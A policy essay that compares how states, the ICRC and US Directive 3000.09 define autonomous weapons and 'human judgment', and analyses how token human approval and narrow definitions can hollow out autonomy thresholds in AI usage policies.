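# Autonomy thresholds in AI usage policies: definitions that token human approval cannot satisfy

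## What is an autonomy threshold, and what does it mean to circumvent one?

An autonomy threshold is the line in a rule beyond which a system counts as too autonomous to use, or needs special permission. Military regulations contain such thresholds, and so do the usage policies of AI laboratories. These policies are the terms on which customers may use a laboratory's models, including any clauses negotiated in a contract. The most prominent threshold concerns "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts how Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon cross it. Under most such rules, a human decision keeps a system on the permitted side, so whether a system is allowed depends heavily on what counts as a human decision.

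In a hypothetical case, targeting software proposes a strike on a house where it calculates that a militia commander is staying. One officer spends twenty minutes on the proposal. She notices that the last clear picture is four hours old, asks for a newer one, checks who else lives in the building, and then approves. Another officer, on a busier shift with sixty more proposals waiting, approves the same strike in a few seconds. The log entry in both cases is that a human approved the strike, and a rule that requires only human approval permits both.

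The second officer's click is a token approval, a formal sign-off that could not realistically have changed the outcome. Speed is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an approval is token. A sailor may need only seconds to confirm that the object closing on the ship is a missile. Even twenty minutes of review adds little if the officer sees only the machine's own summary and has no authority to refuse.

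### From finding a target to attacking it

An attack takes several steps, and software can take over any of them separately. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) quotes a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that lists the steps: search for or detect, identify, track, select, and use force. Software detects when it scans a drone's video and marks anything shaped like a truck. It identifies when it labels one truck a rocket launcher, and it tracks when it keeps the camera on that launcher as it drives off. It selects when it picks that launcher, out of everything the sensors have found, as the target. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a system at the less autonomous end of the range, in which AI draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond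 to them itself.

Most proposed thresholds fall at the last two steps. The ICRC currently defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person switches the weapon on, and sensor readings then trigger force whenever they match a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The definition doesn't require AI, and it includes landmines. It excludes missiles that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. Many states use a similar description, though UNODA's page states that no commonly agreed definition exists.

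A second vocabulary describes where the person stands. The legal scholar Benjamin Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, sets out the usual scheme:

- With a human in the loop, the system can select a target but needs a person's authorisation before it applies force.
- With a human on the loop, it needs no authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it.
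- With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks with neither authorisation nor supervision.

Ships' close-in guns, which shoot down incoming missiles automatically while an operator watches, are on-the-loop weapons. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches a designated area for enemy radars and dives into one, is an out-of-the-loop weapon. Perrin calls both kinds autonomous, but only the out-of-the-loop kind "fully autonomous". Under these definitions, a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" permits a weapon that chooses its own targets and fires at them while an operator watches.

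Decision-support systems, a category close to autonomous weapons, recommend or rank targets or actions and leave the formal decision to a person. The ICRC paper excludes them, and the working description of autonomous weapons in the UN talks would not cover them either, according to an essay by researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. There are sensible reasons to separate the two categories, but the technical difference can be tiny. Software that finds, identifies and selects a target and passes the coordinates to an armed drone is part of an autonomous weapon if no person stands in between. If a screen with a confirm button is added, the same software becomes decision support, though it picks targets the same way. The legal distinction then depends entirely on the approver, the person whose consent the rule requires, and on what that person does with each nomination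 (a proposed target or action).

People in that position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. In a statement to the UN talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned that people defer more as systems become more autonomous, and that oversight could become "nominal" or "performative" as a result.

### What the law asks, and where states argue about it

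International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies regardless of any usage policy. An attacker must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions, including calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. In the ICRC's reading, these duties fall on people and require judgement about the particular situation, since the status of a person or building can change from one hour to the next. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know what it is. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time in which it is active. This is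 feasible only if the area is small, the time is short and there are few possible targets.

States have argued about autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, has done most of the drafting. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as the Associated Press explains in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In September 2026 the GGE finished a report that, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. In November the parties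 agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reports a softened outcome with no commitment to binding rules. A laboratory that borrows its terms from this debate is using words whose meaning governments still dispute.

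### Five routes around a threshold

Circumventing a rule means designing or describing a system so that it meets the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The purpose of an autonomy threshold is, roughly, to ensure that someone able to stop a wrong attack has actually judged whether it should go ahead. There are at least five ways to meet the wording without achieving this purpose.

- Define the forbidden class so narrowly that it is empty. If "fully autonomous" covers only weapons that nobody could switch off after launch, a government can renounce them and give up nothing it planned to build.
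- Move the human decision earlier, into the setting of parameters. An officer authorises attacks on "rocket launchers in this valley until Friday", and the machine picks each launcher.
- Approve in bulk. One signature covers a list of two hundred nominations, most of which the approver never opened.
- Keep an approver who lacks the time, the information or the power to refuse. The person is really there, and really clicks.
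- Tie the rule to a standard the regulated party can change. A contract forbids whatever the customer's own regulations forbid, and the customer later rewrites the regulations.

A narrow definition is an easy way to weaken an entire policy, because every later provision applies only to what the definition covers. Even a strict prohibition can end up applying to nothing. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made this point about the draft report that states considered that summer, arguing that the description of an autonomous weapon is the foundation for all the provisions after it and that states must not reduce its scope.

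The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It adds that a weapon does not fall outside this description merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without such a clause, almost any weapon could be excluded from the description. As the ICRC observes, a human always makes the decision to launch, so a rule that requires only a human decision somewhere in the process rules out nothing. Autonomy also moves the human decision earlier, which SIPRI (2020) describes as putting more distance "in time, space and understanding" between the choice to use force and its consequences.

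An early decision can still be a serious one. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty stretch of sea for half an hour may have thought harder about what it could hit, and have more control over the result, than an approver who clears sixty target nominations a shift, even though the system with the approver in the loop appears safer. Setting parameters becomes circumvention when they are so loose that nobody could have judged the strikes that follow from them. This is why the same GGE draft calls for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

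Bulk approval and the powerless approver are harder to spot from outside because the paperwork is in order. The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Article 36, 2016), and its last three words apply directly to the list of two hundred. They are less useful when an approver looks at each nomination separately but only for a few seconds. The GCSP statement addresses that case better, arguing that whatever adjective states attach to "control", the person needs enough contextual understanding, and the cognitive and physical capacity, to engage critically with the machine's suggestions. It doesn't cover an officer who has that understanding and capacity but may still expect trouble for slowing down the queue.

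The changeable standard differs from the rest because exploiting it requires no change to the weapon or the approval procedure. US policy has long required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a contract that cites this requirement could look well protected. Human Rights Watch writes that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" removed the requirement, a claim that calls for some caution because the organisation itself hedges it and is an advocate in this dispute. Even if the memo changed nothing, a clause that relies on the other side's policy is weak, because it holds only as long as the other side chooses to keep that policy.

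### Disagreement and exploitation

People can favour a narrow definition in good faith. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the negotiations, recorded that in 2017 some participants in the Geneva talks wanted to discuss only future weapons, while others wanted to include existing systems that already had some autonomy. A navy whose crews depend on automatic guns has good reason to fear a definition that covers those guns, and a campaigner has good reason to fear one that excludes every weapon now in use. People can also be sincere in wanting to exclude decision-support systems. The SIPRI researchers think that bringing these systems into the talks might reopen the whole question of definition and send the group back to the beginning.

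Some states say openly how they read a text. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the references to control and human judgment in the GGE's final report create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments may dislike that reading, but they can answer it because it is public. A party exploits a text, by contrast, when it accepts the wording, knows that the others understand it to forbid a certain kind of system, and builds that system anyway because the wording permits it.

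Honest disagreement over a definition is different from exploiting it, but outsiders can rarely prove which occurred because both may produce the same wording. In 2024 Panama complained that a new draft of the GGE's definition had dropped references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" although most of the room supported them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. Some government may have wanted the gap, or the chair may have been looking for wording that nobody would veto; Panama itself granted that finding a middle ground was important. The motive makes little difference to anyone who has to rely on the definition. If the text treats a weapon with merely nominal human input as autonomous, adding a token approver doesn't change the weapon's classification. Without that phrase, a lawyer could argue that a token approver is enough to make the weapon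 non-autonomous.

A more useful test leaves motive aside and identifies the worst system that would still comply with the wording if a party wanted clean paperwork and a fast machine. "No weapon may fire without human approval" permits an officer to approve a strike in seconds, or to approve a list of two hundred names with one signature. It arguably also permits approval given days earlier. "A human must approve each individual attack" rules out approving a whole list at once but still permits approval in seconds. Small points of grammar can also matter. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the GGE to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". If "human" modified only one of them, a government could claim that software supplies the other.

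Every rule would fail this test if it were applied strictly enough, because any usable wording permits something regrettable. A rule that excluded all conceivable abuse would probably also forbid a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. Wordings therefore have to be compared by how bad the worst compliant system is under each and which legitimate uses each one rules out. Finding a gap also doesn't show that anybody has used it. Motive matters again when somebody must decide on a penalty. A laboratory might reasonably give another chance to a customer who misread a clause, and cut off one who planned around it.

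## How have states defined "fully autonomous" weapons, and what does each definition leave out?

In 2017 Norway used "fully autonomous" for weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening. In 2016 France had limited the term to weapons with no communication link to the chain of command, while British doctrine limited it to machines that understand what their commander wants. A drone that hunts for trucks by itself could meet the Norwegian definition. It would not meet the French one if it had a radio link to its commanders, and no weapon that existed at the time met the British one.

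Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) collects twelve definitions that states, the ICRC and NATO put forward between 2012 and 2020. Four elements recur: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. How easily a definition can be circumvented depends heavily on which of these elements it uses.

### What the machine understands

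In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Britain's Ministry of Defence (2011) divided unmanned aircraft into automated and autonomous ones. An automated system follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that such systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and need a human level of situational understanding. It concluded that no aircraft then in service or development qualified, and that a system that followed control rules and lacked that understanding should count as automated, however complex the rules.

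The British definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out nearly every weapon that states argue about in Geneva. Suppose a commander orders an aircraft to keep the enemy from crossing a river. An autonomous aircraft would work out from that order whether to attack the bridge, the trucks or nothing. An aircraft that patrols the bank and attacks anything shaped like a bridging vehicle would count as automated, not autonomous, even though no person picks the vehicles.

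The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) repeated the definition and noted that British policy on autonomous weapons, and Britain's reading of international law, were tied to it. The ministry declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It added that such weapons did not exist and perhaps never would, so the pledge required the UK to give up nothing. A separate promise, that British weapons would always operate under human control, could have restricted more. But the ministry explained that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, with a person setting the parameters. That could describe a crew switching on a missile-defence gun, but it could also mean that an officer who enters a target type in the morning has supplied the human control for every strike that evening.

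Systems that learn from data fit neither British category well. Nobody can read an image-recognition network's rules and predict what it will do, and the network doesn't understand a commander's intent either. Taddeo and Blanchard warn that such weapons end up with an unclear classification or get grouped with automatic ones. They also judged in 2022 that AI was very unlikely to acquire the capacities the British definition required. That looks less certain now that AI models can take a goal stated in plain language and plan their own way to it. But "understanding" is still unworkable as a test for inspectors, because a government can always reply that the software only appears to understand.

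Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that in 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and wanted it changed within eight months. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, as Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. In 2022 the government said it was unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners quoted in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the idea of a line but complained about the lack of detail. The new wording concerns human involvement in the attack rather than the machine's mental abilities, but it doesn't specify how much involvement a given context requires.

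### Conditions that must all hold at once

China's 2018 paper to the GGE listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated them almost word for word, now as the marks of an "unacceptable" system:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
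- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, there is no way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

China proposed considering a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks any one of them is outside the class. A designer can therefore avoid the ban by making the weapon fail whichever condition is easiest to fail. For example, a weapon with a remote off switch fails the third condition, that it cannot be terminated, even if it hunts and kills as it did without the switch. This is true even when the signal takes a minute to arrive and the weapon strikes within ten seconds. China also wrote that the characteristics should "include but not be limited to" these five, and any further condition would shrink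 the class again.

The fourth condition excludes even more weapons. The law of armed conflict already forbids using a weapon that kills regardless of its target, so a ban confined to such weapons would prohibit nothing new. The fifth condition then excludes any of these weapons whose abilities stay within what their makers expected.

"Acceptable" systems, in the same paper, may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict and allow people to suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither category. A munition that attacks only radars, never learns and cannot be recalled after launch lacks two of the five characteristics, so it isn't unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable either. China did not explain how to treat such a weapon, and it left the specific measures for acceptable systems to each country. Lieber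 Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* interprets the scheme permissively, so that any system short of all five characteristics may incorporate autonomy if human involvement is "appropriate".

Taddeo and Blanchard cite an earlier, much broader definition from China's People's Liberation Army. The 2011 definition covers weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Adding an off switch would not exclude a weapon from that definition. The contrast shows that a workable broad definition was available to Chinese diplomats, but it doesn't show what they intended.

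The French definition of 2016, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, also requires a weapon to meet several conditions at once. France described fully autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist". They would operate with "absolutely no link (communication or control)" to the chain of command, move and adapt to their surroundings, and fire without any human intervention or validation. They would most likely also learn, and so be unpredictable. Anything that falls short of this is at most partially autonomous, a term France has since used for weapons that stay within the chain of command. Read literally, the definition excludes a drone that obeys no orders but radios its position to headquarters, because it still has a communication link. Excluding a weapon is even easier if any human validation counts, since a person could then click "approve" without reading.

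The 2017 Dutch definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but only if nobody can stop the attack after launch. It therefore leaves out guns that fire by themselves while a sailor can switch them off. Germany's 2020 definition covers only weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". Read literally, that covers almost nothing, since somebody decides to deploy the weapon.

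The twelve definitions include none from Russia. In a 2017 paper that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, Russia argued that a preventive ban was unjustified because these weapons were a wide and complex class of which humanity's understanding was still "rather approximate". Britain's definition was so demanding that no weapon met it, so neither position required its government to give up a weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard criticise Russia for using the absence of fully autonomous weapons as a reason not to discuss rules. They propose separating autonomy from control, so that states can decide how much control people should keep without first agreeing on how autonomous machines will become.

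### What the machine does

The ICRC's 2016 definition covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Both this definition and the ICRC's current wording apply a functional test, regardless of whether the machine understands anything, learns, has a radio or could be switched off. Most states at the UN use some version of this test, the roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology in 2018. The test also does not include China's condition that the weapon be lethal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics.

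The ICRC's functional test is also cumulative, since the machine must both select and attack targets without human intervention. But it is far harder to evade by adding parts. A designer can escape the Chinese list by adding an off switch or a radio, which leaves the machine's job unchanged, whereas escaping the functional test requires giving a person either the choice of target or the decision to attack. Token approval may still be enough to escape it, because the definition sets no standard for what the person behind a confirm button must know or do.

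The verbs in these definitions are also open to interpretation. The US definition uses "select and engage", and Taddeo and Blanchard cite the scholar Heather Roff's objection that it is unclear whether selecting includes detecting the target. The GGE's December 2025 text has "identify, select, and engage", and the chair added a paragraph to answer the worry that "identify" would narrow the class, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The worry makes sense because every verb joined by "and" is another task that a manufacturer can assign to a human on paper. For example, an engineer could load a launcher's radar signature into the weapon, and the manufacturer could claim that the engineer identified the target.

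### Five systems under five definitions

The table checks five systems against the British doctrine of 2011 and 2017, China's list for "unacceptable" systems, the French definition of 2016, the ICRC's test and the US definition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the US definitions need an update. The core of those definitions dates from 2012 and covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including weapons that a person supervises and can override.

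| System | UK doctrine | China | France | ICRC | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine that explodes under any large ship and has no off switch | No: a fixed trigger | No: it cannot learn | No: it neither moves nor adapts | Yes: a sensor reading triggers the attack | Yes on the wording, but the US directive exempts mines |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching | No: it follows fixed rules | No: the crew can stop it | No: the crew supervises it | Yes: it selects and fires by itself | Yes: supervised weapons count |
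| Radar-seeking loitering munition with no link after launch | No: it follows fixed rules | No: it attacks only radars and cannot learn | Unclear: no link, but fixed target criteria | Yes: it finds and attacks a radar by itself | Yes: same reason |
| Drone that completes an attack after losing its link | No: a pre-programmed response | No: a person controlled part of the task | Probably not: it had a link by design | Only if it picks the target itself | Only if it picks the target itself |
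| Model that ranks targets for a person | No: it supports a human decision | No: a person intervenes | No: a person validates | No: a person decides on the attack | No: it does not engage |

No weapon in the table meets the British or Chinese definition. The mine comes closest to meeting China's criteria. It is lethal, nobody controls it or can stop it once it is in the water, and it sinks civilian ships and warships alike, but it cannot learn. Britain's exclusion of the gun comes directly from the 2017 doctrine, in which the Ministry of Defence gives Phalanx, a widely used close-in gun, as an example of an automated weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard would also exclude mines, but on the grounds that a landmine is merely automatic, since it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal.

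The hardest case to classify is the radar-seeking munition under France's definition. It has no link to its operators after launch and flies, searches and attacks without human validation, so it meets the most distinctive part of the definition. But France also expected a fully autonomous weapon to choose targets independently of criteria set in advance, and this munition only matches radar signals to a stored list. France's statement that fully autonomous weapons did not exist in 2016 also suggests that its definition excludes radar-seeking munitions, which already existed then.

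Both functional definitions exclude the drone if its operator marked a particular truck before the link dropped and the drone then homes in on it, because a person chose the target. They include the drone if it loses contact and then searches the valley for any truck, because no person chose the target. The two drones could be the same model with one software setting changed. The definitions also overlook the fact that, even when the operator has marked the truck, nobody can call off the attack if a school bus pulls up alongside. The Ministry of Defence describes more cautious lost-link procedures, in which the aircraft circles or climbs to regain contact, or flies home.

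No column covers a model that ranks targets, although it may have more influence than the gun over who dies. The law professor Noam Lubell told a UK Parliament committee that definitions keep focusing on weapons, while some of the concerns may arise earlier in the targeting cycle, for instance in identifying objects. Two of the definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard discuss could cover those earlier steps. Switzerland's, for example, covers weapon systems that carry out tasks governed by humanitarian law in "partial or full replacement of a human", notably in the targeting cycle. Choosing whom to propose for attack looks like such a task, though a manufacturer would dispute that ranking software is a weapon system.

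Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition covers a system that can identify, select *or* attack a target on its own, provided its purpose is to exert physical force. They treat human control as a way of operating an autonomous weapon, so a weapon stays autonomous whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Adding a confirm button therefore doesn't change the classification. But the definition alone can't determine what to forbid. That still requires a separate rule about how much control is enough.

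### Empty classes and crowded ones

Critics suspect that some governments support banning autonomous weapons because the ban would cover nothing they plan to build. Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, wrote that British statements "could appear progressive" without constraining the development of increasingly autonomous weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on 13 April 2018 China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The announcements don't contradict each other, since China had offered to ban only use, and a swarm with an off switch would fall outside its list of defining characteristics anyway.

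There is a respectable case for banning weapons before anybody has them. China cites the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as its model, and Taddeo and Blanchard accept that rules can come before a technology. But engineers already knew how to build blinding lasers, so that protocol banned a weapon militaries might have used. Militaries are unlikely to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately, cannot be stopped and develops in unexpected ways. Taddeo and Blanchard also object that focusing on imaginary systems draws attention away from existing ones.

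Governments that resist broad definitions reply that such definitions would cover defensive weapons that most people accept. China argues that a weapon with autonomy at only some stages of an attack need not be indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. Britain made the argument at greater length after a second House of Lords committee asked it in December 2023 to adopt a functional definition. The committee proposed calling a system "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can do everything from identifying a target to carrying out a lethal attack without an operator intervening. A "partially" autonomous system would do only some of this by itself, or do it to a lesser degree.

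*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) rejected the proposal to adopt an official definition. Ministers feared that others would treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, which they called a threat to British defence interests. They also objected that a definition based on what a system can do might cover a weapon whose controls prevent it from acting autonomously in practice. They added that high-speed air defence or an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than an operation in a crowded city.

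The table supports part of this reply. Both functional definitions include the close-in gun, and a ban on everything they cover would take it away from navies that depend on it. But a state can define a weapon as autonomous without banning it. The United States, for example, defines autonomous weapons broadly and permits many of them. The ICRC wanted its definition to include existing weapons so that states could examine what makes some of them acceptable. The objection is strongest when one phrase serves as both the definition and the ban, as in a usage policy that simply forbids "fully autonomous weapons". The British worry about capability also applies especially strongly to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many things that a particular customer will never ask of it.

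Norway's 2017 statement offered a compromise by describing weapons by function but exempting highly automatic systems already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time. This exempts a ship's automatic gun regardless of whether it can understand orders. The exemption would need to specify those limits, or manufacturers could describe any product as tightly constrained.

Britain has preferred not to define fully autonomous weapons. It told the Geneva group in *Characterization of LAWS* (United Kingdom) that definitions risk drawing "arbitrary lines", though United Kingdom (2025) later credited the group's draft text with much of its progress. A written submission quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* warned that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated. That warning is fair, given what happened to Britain's earlier definition. But one speaker in Parallel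 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) observed that having no definition lets the government say it neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous systems. That claim was true almost by definition under the 2017 doctrine, and nobody can test it now that there is no definition. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's current targeting plans.

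## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require under US policy?

The United States permits many autonomous weapons, so its policy depends mostly on the requirements it sets for the people who design, approve and use them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines that phrase, so readers have to infer its meaning from the directive's rules on who approves a weapon, which weapons skip that approval, and what an operator must do for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

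### Categories, approvals and exemptions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by the operator's role in an attack. Its autonomous category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

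Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify seven points. These include that the design allows appropriate human judgment, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials verify seven more points, this time with evidence such as realistic tests and a completed legal review. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets can require it to go through the approval process again.

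In cases of urgent military need, any one of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a similar waiver but did not let it cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. A separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the military services to have the legality of such weapons reviewed, so the change matters less than it seems to.

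The table applies the 2023 text to some invented cases.

| System | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one tank that a gunner picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missiles fired at a tank column that an officer picked, each choosing its own tank | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model that it finds in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No: local defence against objects |
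| The same gun, set to fire at people who come near the ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes: the exemption covers only "materiel" targets |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to jam | Autonomous | No: non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Program that chooses enemy networks and disables them | Outside the directive | No: a cyberspace capability |
| Unarmed drone that finds targets for other weapons | Outside the directive | No: it carries no weapon |

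In 2012, the exemption for local defence covered crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The 2023 text extends it to the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels. Letting a gun fire by itself is harder to justify when it protects an empty drone boat than when it protects a crew who could die within seconds.

The 2023 text also added an exclusion for "systems that are not weapon systems". Targeting software that runs on an ordinary computer and gives an officer a list of targets arguably falls under it, and an AI laboratory's models are more likely to end up in such software than in a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring this software under the directive. The law of armed conflict applies to excluded systems too, but the directive's testing and approval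 rules do not.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

The Pentagon may not develop or field a weapon that fails the senior review, but the directive doesn't require reviewers to reject any particular type of weapon. The three officials could in principle approve a drone that finds and attacks people on its own, if they were satisfied with its testing, its legality and the judgment its users could exercise.

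The directive doesn't require anyone to approve individual attacks either. A Defense Department official suggested otherwise in a June 2026 statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official wrote that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive, which instead defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no human intervention after activation. The official may have meant only that some person always launches the weapon and answers for the result.

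The phrase "designed to allow" also limits the standard, because it applies to the designer. If an operator has a screen that shows everything he needs but approves sixty nominations without looking, the design still complies. Other clauses apply to operators. Anyone who uses such a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. But none of these clauses sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per shift.

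The directive is more specific about the interface, which must make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and give feedback on "system status", so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions". A light showing that the seeker works could count as that feedback, which needn't include the age of the last picture or the number of people who live in the building. Another clause requires data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which would help approvers a good deal if they count as "relevant personnel".

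### Why "appropriate"?

The vagueness is partly deliberate. The United States has argued in Geneva that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, because people can exercise judgment long before an attack. Engineers do so when they design and test the weapon, and a commander does so when ordering its use and choosing where it will operate. The directive's senior review follows this idea by requiring officials to consider judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so they assess the plan for using the weapon as well as the weapon itself.

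People exercise the judgment that matters for a ship's missile-defence gun when they test it and decide when to switch it to automatic. A strike on a house also requires some judgment shortly before the attack, because the most important facts, such as who is inside, may change until then.

This is a good reason not to fix one level of human judgment for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish a level for each type. For example, the Pentagon could require someone to examine recent imagery before any strike on a residential building.

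Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision because it "does not remove ambiguity surrounding key terms". On this objection, nobody states what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The directive does partly specify who decides. The three officials decide on weapons that need senior review. Decisions on exempt weapons are made through the ordinary procurement process, and the department has to document why the exemption applies. In the field, commanders and operators decide. But all these people belong to the department that wants to use the weapon, and none of them has to publish a reason.

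Vague legal standards often become clearer as cases accumulate. Courts have clarified what "reasonable care" means for surgeons by applying it to many operations, but there is no comparable public record for "appropriate." Shortly before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reported that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through the senior review, and offered this as proof of how demanding the review was. Developers keeping their designs in the exempt categories would also explain the lack of attempts. After the revision, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. If officials have since rejected a weapon because it left too little room for judgment, outsiders can't learn from the decision.

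Confusion probably explains some of the avoidance. According to the legal site Lawfare, some leaders in the department believed the 2012 review was in effect a barrier to building autonomous systems. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that the old text required a review without explaining how to start one. The 2023 revision set up a working group to support the reviewers and to advise, on request, whether a weapon needs review.

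Spreading judgment over several people also makes it easy for each to leave the decision to someone else. An engineer may assume that the commander will send the weapon only to empty areas. The commander may assume that the operator will check each target, and the operator may trust the software because the engineer tested it. All three have exercised some judgment, but nobody has judged whether this attack should go ahead. The senior review could catch this because it covers design and use together, but semi-autonomous weapons do not go through that review.

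### When has an operator "selected" a target?

Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to want the semi-autonomous label, which applies if an operator selected the target or the target group. The 2023 text defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class, such as every tank of one model, doesn't qualify. The 2012 version didn't define the term, so a lawyer could have argued that "rocket launchers in this valley" was a group, an argument the 2023 definition makes much harder.

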